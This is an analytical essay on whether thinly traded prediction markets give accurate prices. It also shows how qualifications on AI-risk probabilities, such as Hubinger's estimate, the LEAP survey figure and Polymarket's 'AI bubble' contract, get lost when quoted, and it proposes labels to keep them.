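The small sums in AI markets don't by themselves make their prices useless, because a price that is easy to move may still be right most of the time. Two proposed tests of whether a market has enough trading to be worth quoting are a minimum of 16 traders and a rule about how much money it takes to move the price by five cents. But researchers measure trading in at least four ways, and a market can appear active on one measure and inactive on another.

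Suppose a market on whether an AI company will go public by 2028 has 40 traders and a total volume of $50,000. Two of those traders may have bet $45,000 of that on the day of a rumour six months ago, and the order book may now hold only $30 at the best price on each side. The spread may still be one cent, because somebody has posted those two small orders close together.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
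|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | How many people have had a say | One of them may have supplied most of the money |
| Volume | How much money has changed hands so far | It never falls, so old trades count as much as new ones |
| Spread | The cost of a small trade now | The next order may be many cents away |
| Money needed to move the price | How easily someone could change the price now | People who have posted no orders but would react |

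The measures tend to rise and fall together. Paul Tetlock (a finance professor, not the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock) compared spread, volume and posted orders on the betting exchange TradeSports in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008). The agreement was weak when he pooled all the contracts, because financial contracts had more volume while sports contracts had narrower spreads and more posted orders. *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets* (Hassoun, 2026) points out that posted orders also leave out many traders with moderate views when a market is thin.

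### Small markets that did well

Manifold cites a study of rowing for the claim that 16 traders are enough. For that study, *Prediction Markets*, Christiansen (2007) set up 39 markets on races at five regattas in summer 2006. He chose rowing because the press hardly covers it below national level, so useful knowledge is scattered among the rowers. The 183 traders received no reward for doing well. Christiansen concluded that small markets can be very well calibrated and proposed a minimum number of participants.

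The software opened every crew in a race at the same price, for example 25% in a race of four, so without trading each price would have been a pure placeholder. The 38 markets with complete data ended as follows:

| Final price | Crews | Winners | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 243 | 4 | 2% |
| 5–15% | 81 | 4 | 5% |
| 15–25% | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| 25–35% | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| 35–45% | 8 | 7 | 88% |
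| Above 45% | 19 | 10 | 53% |

The midpoints of Christiansen's price bands give a Brier score of about 0.063. Assigning every crew the base rate of 9.5% would have scored 0.086, and the opening prices would have scored roughly 0.08, so the traders had clearly added information.

The calibration is less impressive than it sounds, because four in five crews had final prices below 15%, so most of the evidence comes from crews that traders expected to lose. There are too few crews at higher prices to judge calibration there. One British crew priced at just over 95% fell ill on the morning of its race and lost, and that one loss spoiled an almost perfect calibration line. The 38 markets are also too few to show whether the threshold is 16 traders rather than 10 or 25.

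Some company markets have also done well with few traders. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes internal markets at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens with 20 to 60 participants. The Hewlett-Packard market forecast printer sales better than the company's usual process. The Siemens market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the planning tools still suggested it could be met. Both companies had trouble getting employees to trade, and subsidized them with a starting portfolio or matched deposits.

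These traders worked for the companies whose sales and deadlines they were predicting, so even 20 of them may have known a great deal together. Twenty strangers betting on the date of AGI have no comparable knowledge. Markets can also be the wrong tool for a small group. *Prediction markets* (Healy et al., 2010) found that in laboratory experiments with few traders, an iterated poll, in which people give estimates over several rounds, beat a market when the information was complex.

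### Studies in which busier markets were no better

Tetlock recorded the prices of one-day TradeSports contracts about every half hour from 2003 to 2006. Longshots tended to be slightly overpriced and favourites slightly underpriced, and this bias was about as large in liquid markets as in illiquid ones. Prices in liquid markets also stayed closer to 50%, especially for financial contracts, so they were less informative about the outcome.

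He attributes this to people who post orders without allowing for what others may know. Suppose someone offers to sell Yes at 60 cents and leaves the order unattended. News arrives that makes Yes worth 80 cents, and better-informed traders start buying. The price can't rise until they have bought everything on offer at 60, so a large volume of forgotten orders slows the rise.

Tetlock's result doesn't apply to the thinnest markets, because he excluded prices from markets with less than $100 of volume or posted orders, or with a spread above 10 percentage points. His busiest group began at only 500 contracts, worth $10 each if they paid out, so he was comparing small markets with somewhat larger ones. His contracts also settled the same day.

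In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) report a similarly odd result from a much larger dataset, 1.2 billion trade records from Polymarket's first exchange, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. They compared Brier scores with several measures of trading for 1,019 of the exchange's markets. The number of trades made no difference, but markets with wider spreads had better scores, by about 0.04 for each extra cent on their measure of spread.

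Qin and Yang suggest that markets with wide spreads forecast better because specialists dominate obscure markets, while popular ones attract people who bet on a feeling. They don't think the wide spreads themselves improve forecasts. The markets with wide spreads may also have had easier questions. Qin and Yang's calculation adjusts for a market's average price, but it treats 2% and 98% as opposites, even though questions at either price are usually easy to score well on.

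The most quoted comparison between platforms also seems to favour small markets. In *Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had far more money at stake. According to Hall and Paschal's *Building the truth machine* (2026), Clinton and Huang found that busier markets were no more accurate even after allowing for the type of event.

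A count of correct predictions is a crude measure, however. It treats a price of 51% the same as one of 99%, and it depends on which contracts a platform lists. Suppose a platform lists ten candidates for a nomination as separate contracts, and the favourite loses to an outsider. The platform was wrong about those two candidates and right about the other eight, so it scores 80% despite missing the winner.

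The order changes when the platforms are compared on the same race. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses trading data provided by Kalshi. On the 2024 presidential race, PredictIt had a Brier score of 0.219, while four markets without its limit, including Kalshi and Polymarket, scored between 0.166 and 0.185. But this was a single event, and because Trump won, the best score went to the market that had given him the highest price. A score of 0.219 corresponds to a steady price of about 53%, and 0.17 to about 59%.

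Their results for the House of Representatives are more useful here. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts, which drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. The contracts' Brier score was 0.241, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. FiveThirtyEight's polling model scored 0.192. In 19 contested Senate races, by contrast, Kalshi beat that model. This suggests that $10,000 of trading over six days may not be enough to make a price informative, though 24 races decided on the same night are a small sample, since one polling error can affect many of them.

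### Polymarket's scores by volume

Polymarket's own accuracy figures show the clearest advantage for busy markets. The last column below gives the share of contracts that would have to resolve Yes for someone to match the score by always forecasting the base rate.

| Volume | Brier score | Base rate that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | 0.09 | 10% |
| $10,000–25,000 | 0.08 | 8.8% |
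| $25,000–100,000 | 0.07 | 7.6% |
| $100,000–250,000 | 0.05 | 5.3% |
| $250,000–500,000 | 0.04 | 4.2% |
| $500,000–1 million | 0.03 | 3.1% |
| Above $1 million | 0.02 | 2.0% |

A base rate of 2% is plausible for popular markets. If a site lists a separate contract for each of the 48 teams in the football World Cup, exactly one will pay out, so someone who knows nothing about football can score 0.020 by answering 1 in 48 for every team. The small markets may also be better than they look. On the Polymarket questions that Li, Li and Cong used to test language models, the base-rate forecast scored 0.216, and 0.09 would be excellent by comparison.

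Without the base rate for each row, readers can't tell from the scores which markets add more information. Suppose 30% of the smallest markets and 3% of the largest resolve Yes. Forecasting the base rate every time would then score 0.21 on the smallest markets and 0.029 on the largest. The smallest markets' score of 0.09 would be a 57% improvement on the base rate, and the largest markets' 0.02 only a 31% improvement.

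Volume also depends on the subject. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) examined 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*. Half drew less than $3,542 each, and the top 1% accounted for 62.4% of all the money. A model using only basic features of each contract explained 22% of the variation in volume (on a logarithmic scale), and adding the topic raised this to 51%. Comparing busy markets with quiet ones therefore partly means comparing different subjects, some of which are harder to predict. If a contract on whether bitcoin will rise in the next 15 minutes is close to a coin toss, its opening price will score about 0.25 however much money people bet.

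People often bet most when the answer is nearly known. On Kalshi's 2024 election markets, 63% of a month's trading volume came in the last five days. A market with $1 million in bets may have had only $100,000 a month earlier, when a forecast would have been more useful. A fair comparison would take every price the same length of time before the result, use markets on the same subject, and report the improvement over the base rate.

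### A natural experiment with tennis

Researchers can avoid some of these problems when something outside a market changes the amount of trading but not the difficulty of the questions. In *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, Brown and Yang (2018) found such a case in the men's tennis tournament held every June at Queen's Club in London. In even-numbered years, the tournament overlaps with the World Cup or the European football championship, or the build-up to one, and some bettors lose interest in tennis.

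The data cover more than 13 million prices from 271 matches between 2008 and 2013. In the football years, trades before matches were about 18% less frequent, though the average trade was no smaller, and the average gap between price and outcome was about 13% larger. Top players were not significantly more common in either kind of year, so differences in which players took part probably don't explain the result.

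But the smaller errors in years without football may partly be because favourites happened to do well. According to the line Brown and Yang fitted to the data, players with a price of 80% won about 91% of the time in those years and about 83% in football years, so prices matched frequencies better when fewer people were trading. With three tournaments of each kind, it is hard to rule out luck.

The evidence for a general threshold is therefore weak. A market needs at least one informed trader who can move the price away from its default, and in a rowing club or a printer company a few dozen people may be enough. Beyond that, subject and timing seem to affect accuracy at least as much as the amount of money does.

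### The five-cent rule

Even if thin markets are accurate on average, a particular price may be wrong on the day somebody quotes it. To address this, Andrew Hall, who teaches at Stanford's business school, and Elliot Paschal estimate how much money it would take to move a market's price by five cents. They call a market "reportable" if moving the price would be expensive and "fragile" if it would be cheap, and they advise news outlets not to report fragile markets. Only 1.3% of the political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket were reportable.

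Hall's essay gives no dollar threshold for "expensive", which makes the 1.3% hard to interpret. Far more markets would qualify at $1,000 than at $100,000. Still, most of these markets are clearly small. For example, a Kalshi contract on whether New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, will raise corporate taxes before 2027 had drawn less than $30,000 in total.

The significance of a five-cent move also depends on the starting price. If a contract goes from 50% to 55%, few readers will think differently about the event. If a contract on an AI disaster goes from 2% to 7%, the reported risk more than triples, and even a one-cent rise would increase it by half. For unlikely events, a sensible measure would be how much it costs to double the price.

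Hall and Paschal report that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices in political markets typically exceeds 20% of the midpoint. That is a wide gap for a contract priced near 50 cents, but a contract with a bid of 4 cents and an ask of 5 cents also has a gap of 22%, although the two prices are only a cent apart.

Hall accepts that thin markets can be accurate, and suggests that some stay thin because the price is already right and nobody can profit by changing it. *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay on market design, goes further, arguing that most people who use these prices never trade, so liquidity is a production cost that a market should keep as low as it can while still producing an accurate price.

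A site's average accuracy does little to protect someone who relies on a single price. Suppose a site has 1,000 thinly traded markets, and somebody pushes one of them from 10%, the true chance, to 30% on the day a newspaper quotes it. The newspaper prints a probability three times too high. That market's expected Brier score rises by 0.2² = 0.04, but the site's average rises by only 0.00004, too little to notice in its record.

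Journalists tend to report a market's price when it jumps suddenly, and in a thin market one person's trade can easily cause a jump. Quoted prices are therefore likely to be less accurate than the same markets' prices on an ordinary day.

A price can pass the five-cent test and still be wrong, but one surprising result doesn't prove a price wrong. In August 2026, a candidate named Hong lost an election in Wisconsin after Kalshi had shown a 95% chance of victory. A Kalshi founder responded that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). That is fair, but the miss is still some evidence against Kalshi's prices. If its 95% favourites win 95% of the time, one in 20 will lose, and if they win only 80% of the time, one in five will. The upset favours the second possibility by 4 to 1, which matters little to someone who has seen hundreds of similar prices prove accurate.

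### Who does the trading

A market's price can reflect fewer opinions than its number of traders suggests. Qin and Yang found that on Polymarket's first exchange, among accounts whose posted orders others accepted, the top 1% made 84.1% of the trades by value. Among accounts that accepted orders, the top 1% made 69.7%. The real concentration may be higher because one person can use several accounts. These figures cover the whole platform, so individual markets may be more or less concentrated.

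Concentrated trading can make a price more accurate if the heaviest traders know more than the rest. On Kalshi's 2024 election markets, people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. Crane and Strumpf used the vote in traders' home areas as a proxy for their politics, and found no connection between that vote and the side heavy traders took. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost, and earned the lowest returns of any group.

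Election traders and sports bettors find out quickly whether they are any good, so over time the skilled ones can make money and bet more. A trader who buys a contract on AI that resolves in 2036 will wait ten years for the result. In the meantime, the largest bets may come from people who are rich or confident, and nobody can judge them by their records on this kind of question.

### Price gaps between platforms

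If two sites offer the same contract at different prices, at least one price is wrong, and traders should be able to profit by buying Yes on the site where it is cheaper and No on the other. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched more than 100,000 events across ten platforms from 2018 to 2025. They found that equivalent contracts differed in price by 2–4% on average, even after accounting for trading costs.

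One reason is that traders can't cancel a bet on one platform against a bet on another, so their money is stuck until both contracts settle. Suppose Yes costs 40 cents on one site and No costs 56 cents on another. Together they cost 96 cents and will pay $1, a profit of about 4%. That is an excellent return if the contracts settle next week, but if they settle in ten years it is only about 0.4% a year, far less than traders could earn elsewhere.

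Contracts with similar wording can also differ in substance. Kalshi's contract on the highest temperature in New York uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. Contracts on AGI can differ much more, since each site has to write its own definition.

A three-point gap between two prices for the same event hardly matters at 50% and 53%, but it matters a great deal at 1% and 4%, because one price then puts the risk at four times the other and a journalist could cite either. Usually there is no second price to check. Only about 6% of the events Gebele and Matthes studied appeared on more than one platform at the same time. Even for US elections, Hall and Paschal found that Kalshi and Polymarket shared just 53% of the resolved contests and 18% of the active ones.

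### What carries over to long-range AI questions

Most trading on prediction markets has little to do with AI. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) estimates that about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. Qin and Yang's science and technology category, which includes AI, weather, space and medicine, had 3,969 markets, compared with 483,663 for sports. A few hundred dollars could move even Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation by 15 cents, so that contract would have failed any serious version of the five-cent rule.

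None of the accuracy studies covers anything like a ten-year question about AI. Tetlock's contracts lasted a day, Brown and Yang looked at prices from the day of each match, and Clinton and Huang covered five weeks. A threshold from these studies might apply to a market on which company will have the highest-scoring model next month, because the answer arrives soon, some traders may know something useful, and similar questions resolve often enough to show who is good at them. None of this is true of a market on AGI by 2036, and traders earn no interest on money tied up in long bets, which can distort the price however many people trade.

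Researchers could test whether extra liquidity makes prices in AI markets more accurate. They would write several hundred questions that resolve after three months, one year or three years, and pay for extra liquidity in a randomly chosen half of the markets at each length. They would then compare prices at fixed dates with the outcomes, a base-rate forecast and a simple poll of experts. Because the subsidized markets would be chosen at random, their questions wouldn't be easier to forecast on average.

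Such a test would need about 250 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.05 in the average Brier score, assuming scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 would take about 1,600 per group. Both numbers would be higher if many of the questions depended on the same thing, such as the general pace of AI progress. Three-year questions can't prove what would happen over ten years, but if the benefit of extra money shrank steadily as questions lengthened from three months to three years, heavy trading would be little reason to trust a price for 2036.

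## How qualifications are lost in citation, and labels that could keep them

Even a probability based on careful work can mislead once people repeat it without its conditions. In two of the four cases below, the organisation that collected the number, rather than a journalist, was the first to misdescribe it.

### "10% by 2030"

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", a period that runs to September 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts.

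Writers soon merged the two statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and credited Coxon with both, although the article itself kept them apart. Two weeks after the posts, the subheading of an Irish Times column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), put the odds of humans still existing by then at "almost 90 per cent". Even Shendruk, whose essay attacks the false authority of such figures, quoted Hubinger word for word but a few lines later restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030".

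Coxon's post is the most likely source of the date, though "within the next decade" is also easy to misread as "by the end of this decade". Hubinger's "Jacob is correct here" made the mistake easier, because it seems to endorse Coxon's date. But someone can agree that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and still think the chance is far below 10%.

Moving the date changes the estimate a lot. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about a 22% chance over ten years. Readers can't work out Hubinger's own figure for 2030 from what he wrote. It could be lower than 4.4%, if he expects most of the danger to come later, or higher, since he gave only a lower limit.

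Other articles lost different details. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) kept the ten-year period but dropped "greater than". *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gave the right year for Hubinger's estimate but attributed the estimate to the man who quit. Fortune (2026) wrote out the ">" as "greater than 10 percent", which makes the lower limit harder to overlook.

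Hubinger's post itself also lacked a qualification. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% P(doom) inside an AI lab "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". If Hubinger meant his number that way, even a reader who saw his exact words would have missed the most important thing about it, which is that it stood for enormous uncertainty.

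### "A 23% chance of rapid progress"

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report from LEAP, its repeated survey of AI experts. According to the report, the average expert thought there was a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute repeated the figure when it announced the report online.

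The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of 2030. The 23% was therefore a forecast of a vote share, which can differ from the probability that the scenario happens. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may be 90% sure that she will win.

The blogger titotal credits Yarrow Bouchard with catching the mistake and illustrates it with an example. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She thinks that if progress is rapid, the panel has a 90% chance of saying so, and that if it isn't, the panel has a 20% chance of calling it rapid anyway. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

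0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%.

If the panel has only a 10% chance of being wrong either way, the result is 28%. The two answers match only if she trusts the panel completely or if its possible mistakes cancel out.

The example concerns the panel's collective verdict, but the arithmetic for the expected share of votes is the same. It can also be run backwards, to see what an expert who answered 23% might have believed about AI:

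| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, so if the panel's share will be either 90% or 20%, with a 23% chance of the higher one, the best forecast is the weighted average, 36%. If the institute scored by the absolute difference between forecast and result, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely outcome. titotal doubts that anybody works this out while answering a survey question three and a half pages long, and thinks many respondents simply gave the chance of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread the question. If most respondents did the same, the original 23% may be close to what they believed,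 but nobody can tell how many did.

By 2 December, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to give 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid", according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the post in which Bouchard first criticised the question. The new wording is accurate but clumsy, and a journalist with little space might well shorten it to a 23% chance again.

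The institute also defended asking about the panel's vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a forecast of the vote can be scored but a forecast of rapid progress itself can't. Ezra Karger added that it helps to separate a person's own opinion from what they expect of others. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict accurately what their colleagues will say. titotal replied that one question can't separate the two. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted this but pointed out that the question was one of the few about AI progress in general.

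titotal's solution is to ask for the probability directly and then ask a second question about the panel, which can be scored. That would make the survey a little longer, but the institute could then publish a probability that somebody had actually given.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It has AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow". A co-author of the report replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The programming part has now happened, four years early, so the lowest option was less extreme than Bouchard feared. But the word "slow" can still influence what people regard as normal, and measuring how much would require a second version of the question.

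### Extinction, or something as bad

AI Impacts has presented answers from its survey of AI researchers under the heading of extinction, although the question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A future in which people live comfortably but never again control anything important would count. The median answer of 5% is therefore an upper limit on the typical researcher's probability of extinction alone, but under that heading it reads as an estimate.

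In their 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they can't control AI. The figure came from the version of the 2022 survey's question that specified loss of control, which also asked about disempowerment as well as extinction. When Harris and Raskin repeated the claim in the *New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they mentioned disempowerment but attributed the answers to more than 700 researchers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 people had answered that version, so half was 81 people.

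Most people who read "extinction" think of everyone dying, and they may not agree that losing power is nearly as bad. AI Impacts could have avoided the problem by adding five words to make the heading "extinction or permanent loss of power". The short heading has some merit, because the survey's wording treats permanent disempowerment as comparable in severity, and someone deciding how much to spend on preventing either may not need to separate them.

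Lists of famous people's estimates mix different events. Axios placed Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate for extinction next to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% estimate that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could include many disasters that leave most people alive, so the list doesn't show that he thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does.

### "A 94% chance the AI trade holds"

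On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 6% chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors that real money was "pricing a 94% chance the AI trade holds through December", meaning that shares in AI-related companies would keep their value. It added that anyone waiting to buy after a fall was betting against the crowd. The article did not give the contract's terms, volume or spread.

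The subtraction is correct, but 94% is the price of a different event. Under the terms of the matching contract, Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, Yes pays only if at least three of these six things happen:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
- A fund that tracks American-listed chip stocks closes 40% below its high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
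- The hourly rental price of an H100, a widely used AI chip, stays at $1.00 or less for five days in a row.
- Shares in at least one of five other hardware suppliers close 50% below their high.

Nvidia and the chip fund could both fall by 35% without meeting any of these conditions. Under the contract, that would count as a year in which no bubble burst. Three weeks later, Thoelcke (2026) reported on the same site, in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*, that Nvidia's shares had fallen that month and that traders in other Polymarket contracts had failed to predict it. The fall did not make the 6% wrong, because the contract did not cover ordinary falls.

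The terms can also make a Yes outcome easier to reach than it sounds. One of the five hardware suppliers is the server maker Super Micro Computer, whose shares were more than 50% below their 2024 peak when trading in the contract began in November 2025. On a literal reading, one of the three events needed for Yes had happened before anyone placed a bet. The acquisition of OpenAI at a very high price would also count towards a "bubble burst", though most investors would see it as a sign of confidence.

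Thin trading was probably not the main problem. By late August, when the price was 12%, traders had exchanged $2.34 million on the version of the contract ending in December 2026. In its description of the contract, Polymarket treats total volume as a sign that the odds are "informed by a deep pool of market participants". But that nine-month total doesn't show how many people traded or how much it would have cost to move the price in October. The 94% would have been misleading even in a very deep market, because the mistake was in the description of the event.

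24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), published on the site the same day, told investors that the figure was too high to ignore. Again, the article did not say what would count as a pause. A 40% chance might be reasonable if a two-day halt in training one model counted, but it would be astonishing if every training run had to stop for weeks.

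Unusual definitions are common on prediction markets. In *Mantic Monday*, his column on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power. The contract would also pay out if something prevented the leader from fulfilling his duties, and Alexander asks whether being stuck in a lift for half an hour would count if it made him miss an important meeting.

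### Two scales instead of one

Climate scientists and intelligence agencies have tried to solve a similar problem by reporting likelihood, the probability of the event, separately from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence behind the judgment. Both groups define their likelihood terms numerically, but the definitions differ. The figures below come from the guidance of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which has applied to US intelligence agencies in this form since 2015.

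| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. These words are also too coarse for arguments about AI catastrophe. The American scale has no word for anything below 1%, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Its term for the AI experts' 3%, "almost no chance," sounds too reassuring for a risk of extinction.

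The confidence scales are more useful for AI. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts and studies as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They normally add a likelihood only if they have enough confidence and some quantitative evidence. Evidence about extinction caused by AI is limited and experts disagree widely, so these rules, applied strictly, would give "low confidence" and no probability.

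The IPCC's 2021 report warned, without giving a probability, that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough to exclude it. Coastal planners can use that warning to decide how much a higher sea wall would be worth to them. A similar statement about AI would describe the catastrophe and what nobody knows about it, without attaching a placeholder such as 10%. It would not help a government choose between two dangers that both "cannot be ruled out", so a rough number is still better for that purpose.

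American intelligence analysts use three levels of confidence: low, moderate and high. Directive 203 forbids them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In January 2025, the CIA assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. A hurried reader could think the CIA considered a laboratory accident improbable, when it meant that the evidence for its conclusion was weak.

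### Do readers understand the scales?

Readers often don't interpret the likelihood words as intended, even when they can look up the definitions. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. In their 2014 study, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions are, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

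The position of the explanation matters a great deal. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the American scale on 924 people. Some saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", some could click to open a table of definitions, some could hover over the word to see its range, and a control group saw no definitions. Answers matched the official meaning 66% of the time with the brackets and 32% of the time in the control group. The table and the hover text made little difference.

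This result suggests why accurate articles did little to prevent misreadings of Hubinger's estimate. Chen's article gave the correct date in the body, but many people read only the headline, and a definition that readers have to look for helps them little more than having none.

There is less research on confidence levels, but it is encouraging. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that "confidence" mixes three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. The last is close to resilience. They found that national security professionals responded differently to each when judging risky decisions. Officials can apparently use this information if someone tells them which of the three is weak, but they can't learn that from "low confidence" alone.

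Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers trust a number less when its author admits doubt. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. When a number came with a range, people saw that it was uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source hardly fell. Verbal warnings reduced trust slightly more. The experiments used facts that statisticians can measure, such as unemployment figures, and the effect on trust might differ when the range runs from 0.1% to 40%, but the results still give publishers little reason to leave out a range.

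In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, used a combined label when he gave the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This is more informative than a bare "at least 10%" because it shows how far the number might fall if his weaker arguments failed. But it gives only lower limits, so readers don't learn what he considered most likely. Hubinger's ">10%" has the same gap.

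### What to print beside a number

A market page could show the highest bid and the lowest ask instead of a single percentage. A market with a bid of 30 cents and an ask of 70 would appear as "30–70, last trade 44, nine days ago". Readers might mistake 30–70 for a range of expert opinion, but they would at least see that nobody has settled on 50%. The page should also show how much money it would take to move the price, the quantity Hall and Paschal's five-cent rule is based on.

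A site could leave out the percentage below some threshold. When the spread is too wide, Polymarket now shows the last trade price, but it could show "no current price" without needing any new data. The automatic feed that now returns 0.5 for a contract nobody has traded could return an empty value, so that a program that doesn't check for missing prices would stop with an error instead of recording even odds.

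Some thin markets are accurate, so a threshold that hides their prices would hide useful information. A market with no displayed price may also have trouble attracting its first traders. Showing them the individual orders but no headline percentage would largely address this. Anyone could defeat a threshold based on the spread alone by posting two one-dollar orders a cent apart, so it should count only orders above a minimum size.

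None of this would have helped with the 94%. The most useful label for a contract like that one is a title that matches its terms, such as "Three of six severe AI industry shocks by 31 December". Polymarket may prefer "AI bubble burst" because it is less dull and more people would share it.

Labels for survey results need to include the exact question, the answer format, who the respondents were and how many answered that version. The American Association for Public Opinion Research already requires its members to disclose question wording, dates and sampling methods. For AI risk, the most useful addition would be the result from a second wording, given to a randomly chosen half of the sample. Readers would see the effect of the format more clearly from "5% or 10%, depending on the wording" than from a footnote. Splitting the sample leaves fewer people answering each version, which hardly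 matters with 2,778 researchers but does with a panel of 60.

If a result depends on a prior, the same sentence should give the range of results from other reasonable priors. Carlsmith published such a range, from about 0.1% to about 40%, but he put it in a footnote, and people have mostly quoted his 5%. The label should also list the inputs that varied, because a range produced by changing one input while fixing the other five is usually too narrow.

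### Newsrooms and forecasting sites

News organisations have long had rules about polls. In 2018, the Associated Press told its journalists that a poll previewing an election must never be the headline, the lead or the only subject of a story. It also expects them to report who carried out a poll, when and how. Newsrooms don't yet seem to have a comparable, widely followed code for prediction markets, although the same rule would work well. If editors had applied it to P(doom), they would have printed Hubinger's estimate in the body of their articles, where there was room for the words that qualified it.

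Some newsrooms may find it awkward to write strict rules. Kalshi and Polymarket have partnerships with many media companies, according to Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem*. Both also publish directly to millions of people on social media, where no editor adds the contract terms. Axios lists false posts from both, including a quotation that Polymarket wrongly attributed to Jeff Bezos and a claim by Kalshi that the US and Denmark were in talks about buying Greenland. A Kalshi spokesperson said the company rarely relies on inaccurate sources, and that a few errors among hundreds of posts are different from making up news for engagement. The 6% and 40% figures both first appeared in posts on Polymarket's account, so a link to the contract terms or a short summary of them would have to be included in those posts.

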